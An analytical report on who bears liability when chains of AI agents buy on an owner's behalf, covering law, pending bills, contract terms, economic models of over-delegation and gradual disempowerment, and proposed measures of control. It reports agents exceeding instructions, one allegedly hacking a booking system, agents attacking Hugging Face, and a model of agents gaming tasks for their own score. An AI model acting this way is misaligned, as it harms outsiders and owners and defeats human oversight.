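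In November 2026 Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Other large banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts altogether, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, and lawyers expect litigation.

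If the bank doesn't have to pay, the owner can try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). No US statute clearly settles this, and Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

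Many of these disputes will be about things nobody mentioned. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analysis, calls such purchases "misauthorized". The user delegated something, and the agent and the payment were genuine, but the result is not what the user agreed to. The user, merchant, payment company and agent platform may each have a plausible account of what happened but only part of the record.

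### Harm to people outside the chain

A delegation chain can also harm someone who never dealt with any of its members. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's spot.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove a claim, and a company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm or that another company was at fault.

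The EU's AI Act sorts companies by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its professional work. The research company would be a provider if it built and marketed its agent, and a deployer if it only used somebody else's. The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring, so few of them would apply to a market report. The Act mainly imposes regulatory duties, and most claims for compensation depend on other laws.

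Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that these rules assume a single agent. They presuppose that a human chose a particular AI system and that somebody can identify its developer. When one company's agent picks another company's agent while a job is running, no human has chosen the combination. She sees trouble for three legal doctrines:

- *Component parts.* Product liability distinguishes the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. A court would have to decide whether the lead agent's developer "assembled" a set of agents that it never selected.
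- *Respondeat superior.* This rule makes an employer answer for its employees' wrongs. Srinivasan argues that it needs a principal who authorised the specific action, and that the line of authorisation breaks between companies.
- *Joint wrongdoers.* Several companies can share liability for one injury, but somebody has to show what each contributed, and agents often leave no record of their exchanges.

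Her objection about joint wrongdoers is the most persuasive, because investigators can rarely identify the step that caused a failure. Her point about employers is less convincing as she puts it, because employers routinely answer for acts they never authorised, as long as the employee was doing the job at the time. The real obstacle is that an outside supplier isn't an employee, and a customer normally isn't liable for an independent contractor's wrongs.

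Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of three companies can no longer use the AI's autonomy as an excuse. But the wording she quotes covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so presumably none of the three can.

An injured person can also use a good deal of existing law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. Dickinson Wright describes two US cases in which courts let claims against suppliers proceed. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) involved product liability claims against a chatbot company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that the vendor of a hiring tool was the employer's "agent" and so liable for discrimination.

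The company at the top may still be liable even if no human chose the later agents. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a person who carelessly picks an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking other agents, the more likely claim is negligent supervision. In the market report example, a court could ask whether the research company took reasonable care over which suppliers its agent could hire, without having to find a human who chose the broker.

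An injured person will usually find somebody to sue. Srinivasan's argument is strongest where every company took reasonable care and the harm arose from the combination, or where the victim can't prove which company was careless. She proposes mandatory records at every handoff, verifiable identities for agents, and rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the lead agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would give the victim a clear defendant, but in the market report example, the assistant's developer could be presumed mainly responsible for the research agent's mistake.

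### Bills before Congress

US senators have responded mainly to hacking. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Despite the number of agents, there was only one company to hold responsible. The legal difficulty was intent, because hacking laws generally require somebody to have acted knowingly.

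Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. Recklessness is normally a state of mind, so courts would have to decide what it means for a program.

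The bill would not help the owner of the market report, since buying unlicensed data isn't hacking. In a chain that did involve hacking, each company would apparently answer for the agents it runs. The owner wouldn't become liable just because its $40 eventually paid for someone else's agent.

The bill was still pending on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright, but its prospects look poor. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley is at odds with the White House and much of his party. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents, according to the payments company Chargeflow, though he also warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. Meanwhile, a non-profit group and Florida's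 attorney general have both sued OpenAI under existing law.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals with handoffs more directly. It would require large online platforms to let consumers authorise agents to act for them. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* summarises the June draft, under which the company providing such an agent couldn't pass the user's authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. Warner introduced the bill in July as S. 5051. A consent rule like this would apply to an assistant that gave its owner's login to another company's agent. It might not apply to an ordinary purchase from the research company, which gets an order and some money but no authority over the owner's accounts.

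### How contracts move the loss

Contracts can undo much of what these rules achieve. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI companies has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the assistant is supplied under such terms and leaves the republishing condition out of the order, the owner has no claim against the research company, which delivered what was ordered, and may have none against the assistant's supplier.

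Terms like these bind only the companies that agree to them. The firm that collected the figures never accepted the terms, so it could still sue the AI company if it had a case. The AI company might then try to recover any damages it paid from its customer.

Liability caps can have a similar effect further down the chain. Suppose the owner pays $5,000 to settle the complaint, and the research company's terms limit its liability to the report's $40 price. The owner then gets back at most $40, however clearly the records show that the research agent was at fault. If the broker's terms have the same kind of clause, the research company recovers at most $25 from the broker.

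A large customer can negotiate its contracts, unlike someone spending $50. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to check whether their contracts with agent platforms and suppliers settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, and give access to the logs needed to prove that it did. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill, would help smaller customers by making developers and deployers liable for harm and restricting "unconscionable" limits on liability.

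### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues suggest building a stopping point, called a *liability firebreak*, into the chain. There, an agent's operator must accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain, or the agent must stop and ask the owner for new authority.

Suppose the delegation chain for the market report had a firebreak at the research company. Before its agent could hire the broker, the company would have to accept or refuse responsibility. If it accepted, the owner could claim the full $5,000 from it, whether the research agent, the broker or the dataset service made the mistake, and wouldn't need to know that the last two existed. If it refused, its agent would have to ask the owner, who could either approve the broker and bear the risk or look for another supplier.

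This resembles the rule for legal subagents, where the agent who appoints a subagent answers for its conduct. A firebreak would extend the same idea by contract to ordinary suppliers, which section 3.15 doesn't cover. Similarly, in construction, the main contractor answers to the client for the electrician's mistakes.

The protection costs money. If one report in a hundred led to a $5,000 claim that the research company couldn't pass on to a supplier, accepting responsibility would cost it an average of $50 a report, more than the $40 it now charges. Many owners would rather buy the cheaper report and take the risk. A firebreak would make more sense when a mistake could cost far more than the owner can afford to lose.

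An operator with no assets could also accept unlimited responsibility at every firebreak and then go bankrupt at the first claim, which would make its promise to pay worthless. Insurance or a deposit would prevent that, but somebody would have to check them, and the check would have to be automatic for an agent that deals with a new supplier every few minutes. A firebreak also wouldn't stop outsiders from suing the owner, who would have to defend the claim and then recover the cost.

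### A model of who should bear the cost

If companies can pass the cost of a bad handoff to somebody else, they may create too many handoffs. Hoshino models this mathematically in *The Price of Over-Delegation*, assuming that each handoff has a cost because context gets lost, audits become harder and responsibility becomes less clear. A regulator first sets *γ* (gamma), the share of that cost that developers must bear. Developers then decide where to divide a job's sequence of steps between agents.

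A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Each handoff costs $5 in total, and each brings a smaller gain than the last. The right-hand column is for a developer who bears half the cost (*γ* = 0.5):

| Handoffs | Total gain | Total cost | Net value to everyone | Net value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $7.50 |
| 2 | $16 | $10 | $6 | $11 |
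| 3 | $20 | $15 | $5 | $12.50 |
| 4 | $23 | $20 | $3 | $13 |
| 5 | $25 | $25 | $0 | $12.50 |

Two handoffs would be best overall, but the developer does best with four. The extra two make the developer $2 better off and everyone together $3 worse off.

Hoshino proves that whenever *γ* is below 1, developers settle on chains strictly longer than the best length for society. The resulting loss, expressed without units, doesn't depend on the length of the job, the productivity of the agents or the overall cost of handoffs.

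The proof that developers settle on a single outcome treats the number of handoffs as a continuous quantity. If handoffs are counted in whole numbers, a small gap may not matter. In the example, a developer who bore 90% of the cost would still stop at two handoffs.

Making developers bear the full cost isn't necessarily the best policy, because enforcement costs money. Hoshino's regulator raises *γ* until the benefit of a further increase equals the extra cost of enforcing it. The remaining loss is proportional to the square of the enforcement cost.

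A simplified version shows why. Near full liability, let the loss from excess handoffs be ½*a*(1 − *γ*)² and the cost of enforcement be *eγ*, where *a* and *e* are constants. The total is smallest when 1 − *γ* = *e*/*a*, which leaves a loss from excess handoffs of *e*²/(2*a*). Halving *e* therefore cuts that loss to a quarter. This is why cheap, reliable records of who hired whom could be worth a lot to a regulator.

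The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how long real chains are or should be. Its main premise is plausible, since a supplier whose customers are "solely responsible" for mistakes bears little of the loss directly. But customers who get bad reports may stop buying them, so the supplier would bear some of the loss even without a regulator. GitHub cut back on delegation in its coding agent because unnecessary handoffs were slowing the product down. Excess handoffs are more likely when the customer can't see the damage until much later, as with a dataset whose licence nobody checked.

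## Do longer chains show loss of human control or ordinary specialisation?

Hoshino models excess handoffs as a cost that somebody should bear. Other researchers worry that people will gradually lose influence over the economy as AI systems take over its work and decisions, and that nobody could compensate them for this loss. Longer chains of agents might be a sign of that loss, or they might only mean that buying from specialists has become cheaper, as it has many times before.

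### How influence could fade without any failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to take part. A company that depends on its staff has to pay them, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has to care whether its citizens have jobs. If AI systems do the work, this dependence weakens, even if nobody changes a law or takes away a right.

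This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning or rebelling. A company that replaces its purchasing staff with agents may be making a sensible decision, and may have little choice once its competitors have done the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce each other. For example, people who earn less have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want, and people with little economic influence may find it harder to get the rules changed.

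The paper doesn't claim that long delegation chains cause any of this, and one of its examples of an economy that serves people is the long supply chain for coffee. The researchers suggest measuring "unsupervised AI spending", which could be huge even if every agent paid its suppliers directly. They also quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's "production web" scenario, in which automated companies trade with each other in a closed loop. This isn't a long delegation chain either, because a loop has no owner at the top.

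### What long chains would add

The connection between long chains and disempowerment is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Each handoff to an agent may replace a person who used to make a decision. A human broker might ask what the sales figures are for, or remember that a dataset has a bad reputation, and can refuse the job or call a journalist. In the market report, three agents make the purchasing decisions after the owner sets the task, and none is likely to do any of this unprompted. They can also fail to pass on the owner's condition.

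Long chains also weaken consumer choice, one of the open forms of control. An owner can't object to how the dataset service collects its figures without knowing that the service exists. If the owner does object and stops buying from the research company, the dataset service loses a small part of one customer's business and probably never finds out why.

Loss of human control depends more on how many decisions people stop making than on the length of the chain. A company that replaced all its staff with one agent would remove far more human decisions than a company whose staff ordered a report through ten agents.

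### The case for ordinary specialisation

Someone who buys a cup of coffee usually can't name the farm, exporter or shipping line, but they can compare prices, ask the café for a refund and rely on food safety law. Few people would call this a loss of control, and most would have much worse coffee if they had to understand the whole supply chain before buying.

Transaction cost economics goes back to Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 why companies make some things and buy others. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents may be able to find suppliers, agree terms with them and check their work at very low cost. They expect companies to change what they make and what they buy, and people to use agents for jobs that weren't worth the effort before.

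*Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to companies that sell a complete AI service for one field, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the complete service because assembling the parts themselves cost more than the seller's markup. An agent can now assemble them, so customers have less reason to pay for the complete service.

Cheaper contracting can shorten chains as well as lengthen them. If the assistant could find the dataset service itself, it could buy the figures for $15 and pay the research agent $15 to analyse them. Every payment would then have depth 1, and the owner would save the broker's $10. The chain would also be wider, because the assistant would deal with more suppliers directly.

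Companies might also keep more work in-house. A company can copy improvements in one agent to its others, and agents get better with more data, so *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) expects firms to naturally tend to get larger if AI lowers their costs as they grow. Agents might then spawn other agents instead of subcontracting. *The Headless Firm* (2026) expects cheaper coordination to shrink companies, but unevenly, because work that depends on a company's own records or on strict governance is hard to outsource. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that dividing work among agents helps only when the gains from specialisation, parallel work and checking exceed the cost of the handoffs.

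Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish where work enters a system from where somebody reviews it, signs it off and answers for it. Agents make it easy to move work to another company, but responsibility for it may stay with the original one. They predict that companies will buy outside work when the output is easy to check and a contract can transfer responsibility for it, and will otherwise keep the evidence and the sign-off in-house.

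If that is right, ordinary business caution will keep much of the riskiest work out of long chains. But the theory rests on illustrations from fields such as auditing and health care, and nobody has tested it on agents' purchases. It also depends on the buyer knowing which outputs are hard to check. The owner of the market report may not have realised that the right to republish was one of them.

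### The best reply on each side

People who worry about disempowerment can accept the coffee example and still object. Prices, refunds and law work because people have money to spend, notice when something is wrong and have enough influence to change the rules. The example shows that a long chain is harmless under those conditions, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the conditions may disappear. Shahidi and colleagues, who are much more optimistic about agents, also accept that adopting them could be rational for each person and company and still leave everyone with a poor result.

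*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how far prices alone can restrain agents that nobody fully controls. Each firm in the model has one AI agent, which values both the firm's profit and a score on a task the owner never asked for, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. The agent diverts computing power to that task until the last unit adds as much to its score as it costs in expected profit.

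If every agent diverts more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, so each agent has more reason to return to it. This price adjustment limits how much the agents divert, but it works by lowering human workers' wages.

Pinter then adds a shared danger. The more the agents divert, the higher the probability *q* of a loss that leaves every firm with only a fraction *ρ* of its output. On average, firms keep 1 − *q* + *ρq* of their income, which is 95% if they have a 10% chance of losing half. The loss doesn't affect the agents' scores, so as the risk rises, useful work becomes less attractive to them and they divert more. The economy can then have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

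Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers produced a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak reassurance, since these values are AI models' guesses about AI models. Pinter's model also has no chains, so it can't show whether diversion would stay low after four handoffs. It might not, because a broker's agent that pursues the broker's profit won't necessarily protect the owner's.

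Defenders of specialisation can reply that people resist losing influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes it worse but not feedback that slows or reverses it. People who expect to lose out may organise, strike or demand new laws. They may do this long before the danger is real, just as depositors who fear a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money.

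Delegation also normally leaves the owner able to change the task, withdraw the budget or hire somebody else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An owner who is unhappy with one market report but still has options for changing course is far from disempowered in that sense.

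Online advertising gives this reply some support, since advertisers largely stopped paying for made-for-advertising sites once audits identified them. But they could react only to what they knew about, so Jedlička's reply is strongest for chains with good records and an identifiable company to complain to.

### Depth weighted by spending

To test which account fits better, researchers would first need a sensible measure of chain length. The longest path is a poor choice, because one five-cent purchase at depth 6 would make a chain look deep even if the other $50 went straight to a single supplier. An average depth weighted by the money spent at each level avoids this problem.

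In the market report, the four payments add up to $90 and the owner's outlay is $50, so the average dollar passes through 90/50 = 1.8 payments. The same figure comes from looking at where each dollar ends up:

| Depth | Paid at this depth | Kept by the recipients | Depth × amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | $25 | $10 | $20 |
| 3 | $15 | $15 | $45 |
| Total | $90 | $50 | $90 |

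A dollar kept by the dataset service has been paid three times, so it counts three times in total payments. The average depth of the owner's dollars is therefore also $90/$50, or 1.8.

This works for any chain. Let *P*₁ be the total paid at depth 1, which is the owner's outlay, *P*₂ the total paid at depth 2, and so on. The recipients at depth *d* keep *P*_d − *P*_(d+1). Multiplying each amount kept by its depth and adding up gives

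(*P*₁ − *P*₂) + 2(*P*₂ − *P*₃) + 3(*P*₃ − *P*₄) + … = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

Dividing both sides by *P*₁ gives the average depth, weighted by where the money ends up, on the left and total payments divided by outlay on the right. The two are equal as long as every payment belongs to the owner's job. If a company pays out more than it received, the two sides are still equal, but one of the weights is negative, so the result is no longer a true average.

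The calculation needs every payment in the chain, so chains with poor records look shorter than they are. Using only their own records, the owner would divide $50 of payments by $50 of outlay and get 1.0. If the research company disclosed the $25, the figure would rise to 1.5. It would reach 1.8 only if the broker also disclosed what it paid.

Circular payments raise the figure instead. If the broker transferred its $25 between two of its own wallets four times, total payments would rise to $190 and the average to 3.8, without any new company or decision. This happens on x402, where operators inflate the count by paying themselves. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found that 54.08% of the value on Base was in self-payments or closed loops. Leaving that money in total payments but removing it from the outlay would more than double the ratio.

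Critch and Russell's production web would raise the ratio too, since automated companies would pay each other more and more for every dollar a person spent. A very high figure could therefore come from fraud or from the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues. An investigator would have to look at who controls the companies in the loop to tell the two apart.

### The length of ordinary supply chains

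The economist Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, used the same kind of average to measure production in the United States. A stage is a plant, meaning a single site such as a factory or an office. A product made without any bought inputs has one stage. For anything else, the number of stages is

*N*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *μ*ᵢⱼ*N*ⱼ

where *μ*ᵢⱼ is the amount spent on input *j* for each dollar of product *i*. In the market report, the dataset has one stage. The broker spends $15 of its $25 on the dataset, so its product has 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 stages. The research agent's company spends $25 of its $40 on the broker's product, which gives 1 + 0.625 × 1.6 = 2. Averaging this with the one-stage model use, by how much the owner spent on each, gives (40 × 2 + 10 × 1)/50 = 1.8 again.

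Fally's figures for 1992 give an idea of what is normal:

| Product or sector | Average number of stages |
|---|---|
| Meat packing | 3.49 |
| Cars | 2.79 |
| Manufacturing, average | 2.19 |
| Services, average | 1.75 |
| US Postal Service | 1.34 |

For the US economy as a whole, the average was below 2 in every year Fally measured between 1947 and 2002 except 1947 and 1958. A market report with an average depth of 1.8 would not stand out. (The comparison flatters the report a little, because the example doesn't count what the research company spends on servers, and Fally's tables include that kind of purchase.)

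More surprisingly, the average chain length fell by more than 10% over about fifty years. For tradable goods other than petroleum, it fell from about 2 to 1.6. Part of the overall fall came from the growth of services, which need fewer stages. Production also shifted towards adding more of a product's value near the end of the chain. Transport became much cheaper over the period, yet imports lengthened chains only slightly. Cheaper contracting between agents may therefore not lengthen their chains.

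But Fally's average can fall while the number of links rises, if the added links are cheap. It measures how much value each stage adds, not how many decisions are made or how important they are. In the market report, the dataset cost only $15, but its licence could lead to a $5,000 claim. The handoff where an agent dropped the republishing condition cost even less, so it would barely affect the average.

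Fally couldn't follow individual products from plant to plant either, because the data didn't exist. But Fally proved that in an economy without foreign trade, the average depth equals total output divided by total value added, and both totals are in the national accounts. Researchers could use the same shortcut for agents. Every company that sells to agents would report only what it received and how much of that its agents paid to other companies in the survey. If those amounts add up to *R* and *Q* respectively, the average depth is *R*/(*R* − *Q*). For the market report, that is $90/($90 − $40), or 1.8.

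No company would have to name a supplier or match one payment to another, so brokers might well agree to take part. The survey would still need totals from nearly everyone, and companies would have to leave out transfers between their own accounts. It would give the average for an economy of agents, but the owner of one report would learn nothing about that report.

### Why depth alone misleads

Even an accurate average chain length wouldn't show whether owners are in control. A company that charges a fixed price and accepts responsibility for all its suppliers could add five more without leaving the owner worse off.

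*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) formalises this point. It defines an agent's divergence as the difference between the agent's objective and the owner's welfare. If each handoff adds a further divergence Δ, the last agent's total divergence is Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ. One agent that adds a large divergence can therefore depart further from the owner's aims than a chain of five agents that add none. Later divergences can also cancel earlier ones. Unlike Williamson's formula for control loss, this sum allows the damage to vary between handoffs.

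Perrier also proves that competitive markets can remain efficient with such agents, under several conditions. One is that the final agent's divergence must be part of the owner's costs when the owner decides what to buy. Buying from a supplier that accepts full responsibility comes close to meeting this condition, because the supplier has to charge for the mistakes it expects its own suppliers to make.

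A single agent can leave the owner with less control than a long chain does. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A system that chooses the options and describes their advantages can gain real authority even if a manager signs off every decision. Even at depth 1, if the assistant shows the owner three research companies and recommends one, it has already ruled out every company not on the list.

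### Four measures read together

A better test would consider chain depth alongside three other measures. This combination is the report's own proposal, and nobody has tried it on real spending.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Depth weighted by spending | total payments divided by the owner's outlay |
| Traceable share | fraction of the outlay that the owner can follow to its final recipients |
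| Handoffs since the last human decision | for each payment, the handoffs between a person's last decision about it and the agent that pays; report the highest |
| Covered share | fraction of the outlay for which an identifiable company has accepted responsibility, including for its suppliers, and is able to pay |

The traceable share is the equivalent for money of attribution completeness, which Nian and colleagues use to measure actions. A payment's handoff count equals its depth unless a person steps in after the owner sets the task. The count for the $15 payment in the market report is three, but it would have been one if the research agent had asked the owner to approve the broker.

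The count should reset only when a person makes a real decision, not when someone approves requests without reading them. A decision by a manager at the broker shouldn't reset it either, at least when the aim is to measure the *owner's* control, because that manager works for the broker.

The covered share needs to be reported alongside any cap on liability. In the market report, if the research company guaranteed its data but capped its liability at $40, and the model provider accepted no liability, the covered share would be 80%, but the cover wouldn't help much with a $5,000 claim. How much cover is enough depends on what could go wrong. A covered share of 50% might be fine for draft illustrations but far too low for a property purchase. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks with irreversible effects, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, need stricter liability firebreaks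 than reversible tasks do.

### Two museums

Suppose a museum wants an audio guide in ten languages. The museum's director approves a production company and a fixed price of $2,000, and the museum's assistant places the order. The production company's agent pays a translation agency $1,200, the agency's agent pays a voice service $700, and the voice service's agent pays a software company $300. The director also approves the voice before the agency hires the voice service.

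The payments total $4,200, so the weighted depth is 2.1. The deepest payment is at depth 4. The production company and the agency disclose what they paid, so the museum can trace the $800 and $500 they kept, which is 65% of its money. No payment is more than one handoff from a decision by the director. The production company accepts responsibility for all its suppliers and has insurance for claims of up to $100,000, so the covered share is 100%. If one of the voices turns out to be an unauthorised copy of an actor's, the museum can take the matter to the production company.

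A second museum gives an agent $2,000 a month to buy pictures and product descriptions for its online shop. The agent buys directly from several hundred sellers, who make everything themselves. Most are known only by a wallet address. Of the $2,000, $300 goes to named sellers that guarantee their work. The agent's supplier accepts no responsibility for what the agent buys. Once a month, the director reads a summary written by the agent.

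| | Market report | Audio guide | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth weighted by spending | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Traceable share | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Handoffs since the last human decision | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Covered share | 80%, up to $40 | 100%, up to $100,000 | 15% |

The second museum has the least control over its money, although the shop agent looks the safest of the three by depth alone. If a photographer complains about a picture, the museum probably can't find the seller or recover its loss, and the director knows only what the agent included in the summary.

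The handoff count doesn't distinguish between the two museums, because it leaves out how long ago a human made the decision and how many purchases relied on it. The first director made two decisions about one guide, while the second made a single decision that now covers hundreds of purchases. Kulveit and colleagues' measure of unsupervised AI spending would show this difference, so it should be used alongside the four measures if anyone can collect the data.

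Changes over time would be more informative than one set of figures. If average depth rose while the traceable and covered shares held steady and people kept making the important decisions, specialisation would be the better explanation. If those shares fell and people made fewer of the decisions, owners would be losing control of their purchases, even if chains were getting shorter. That alone would not confirm the larger fear, because people could keep excellent control over what their agents buy and still lose their jobs and political influence to AI.
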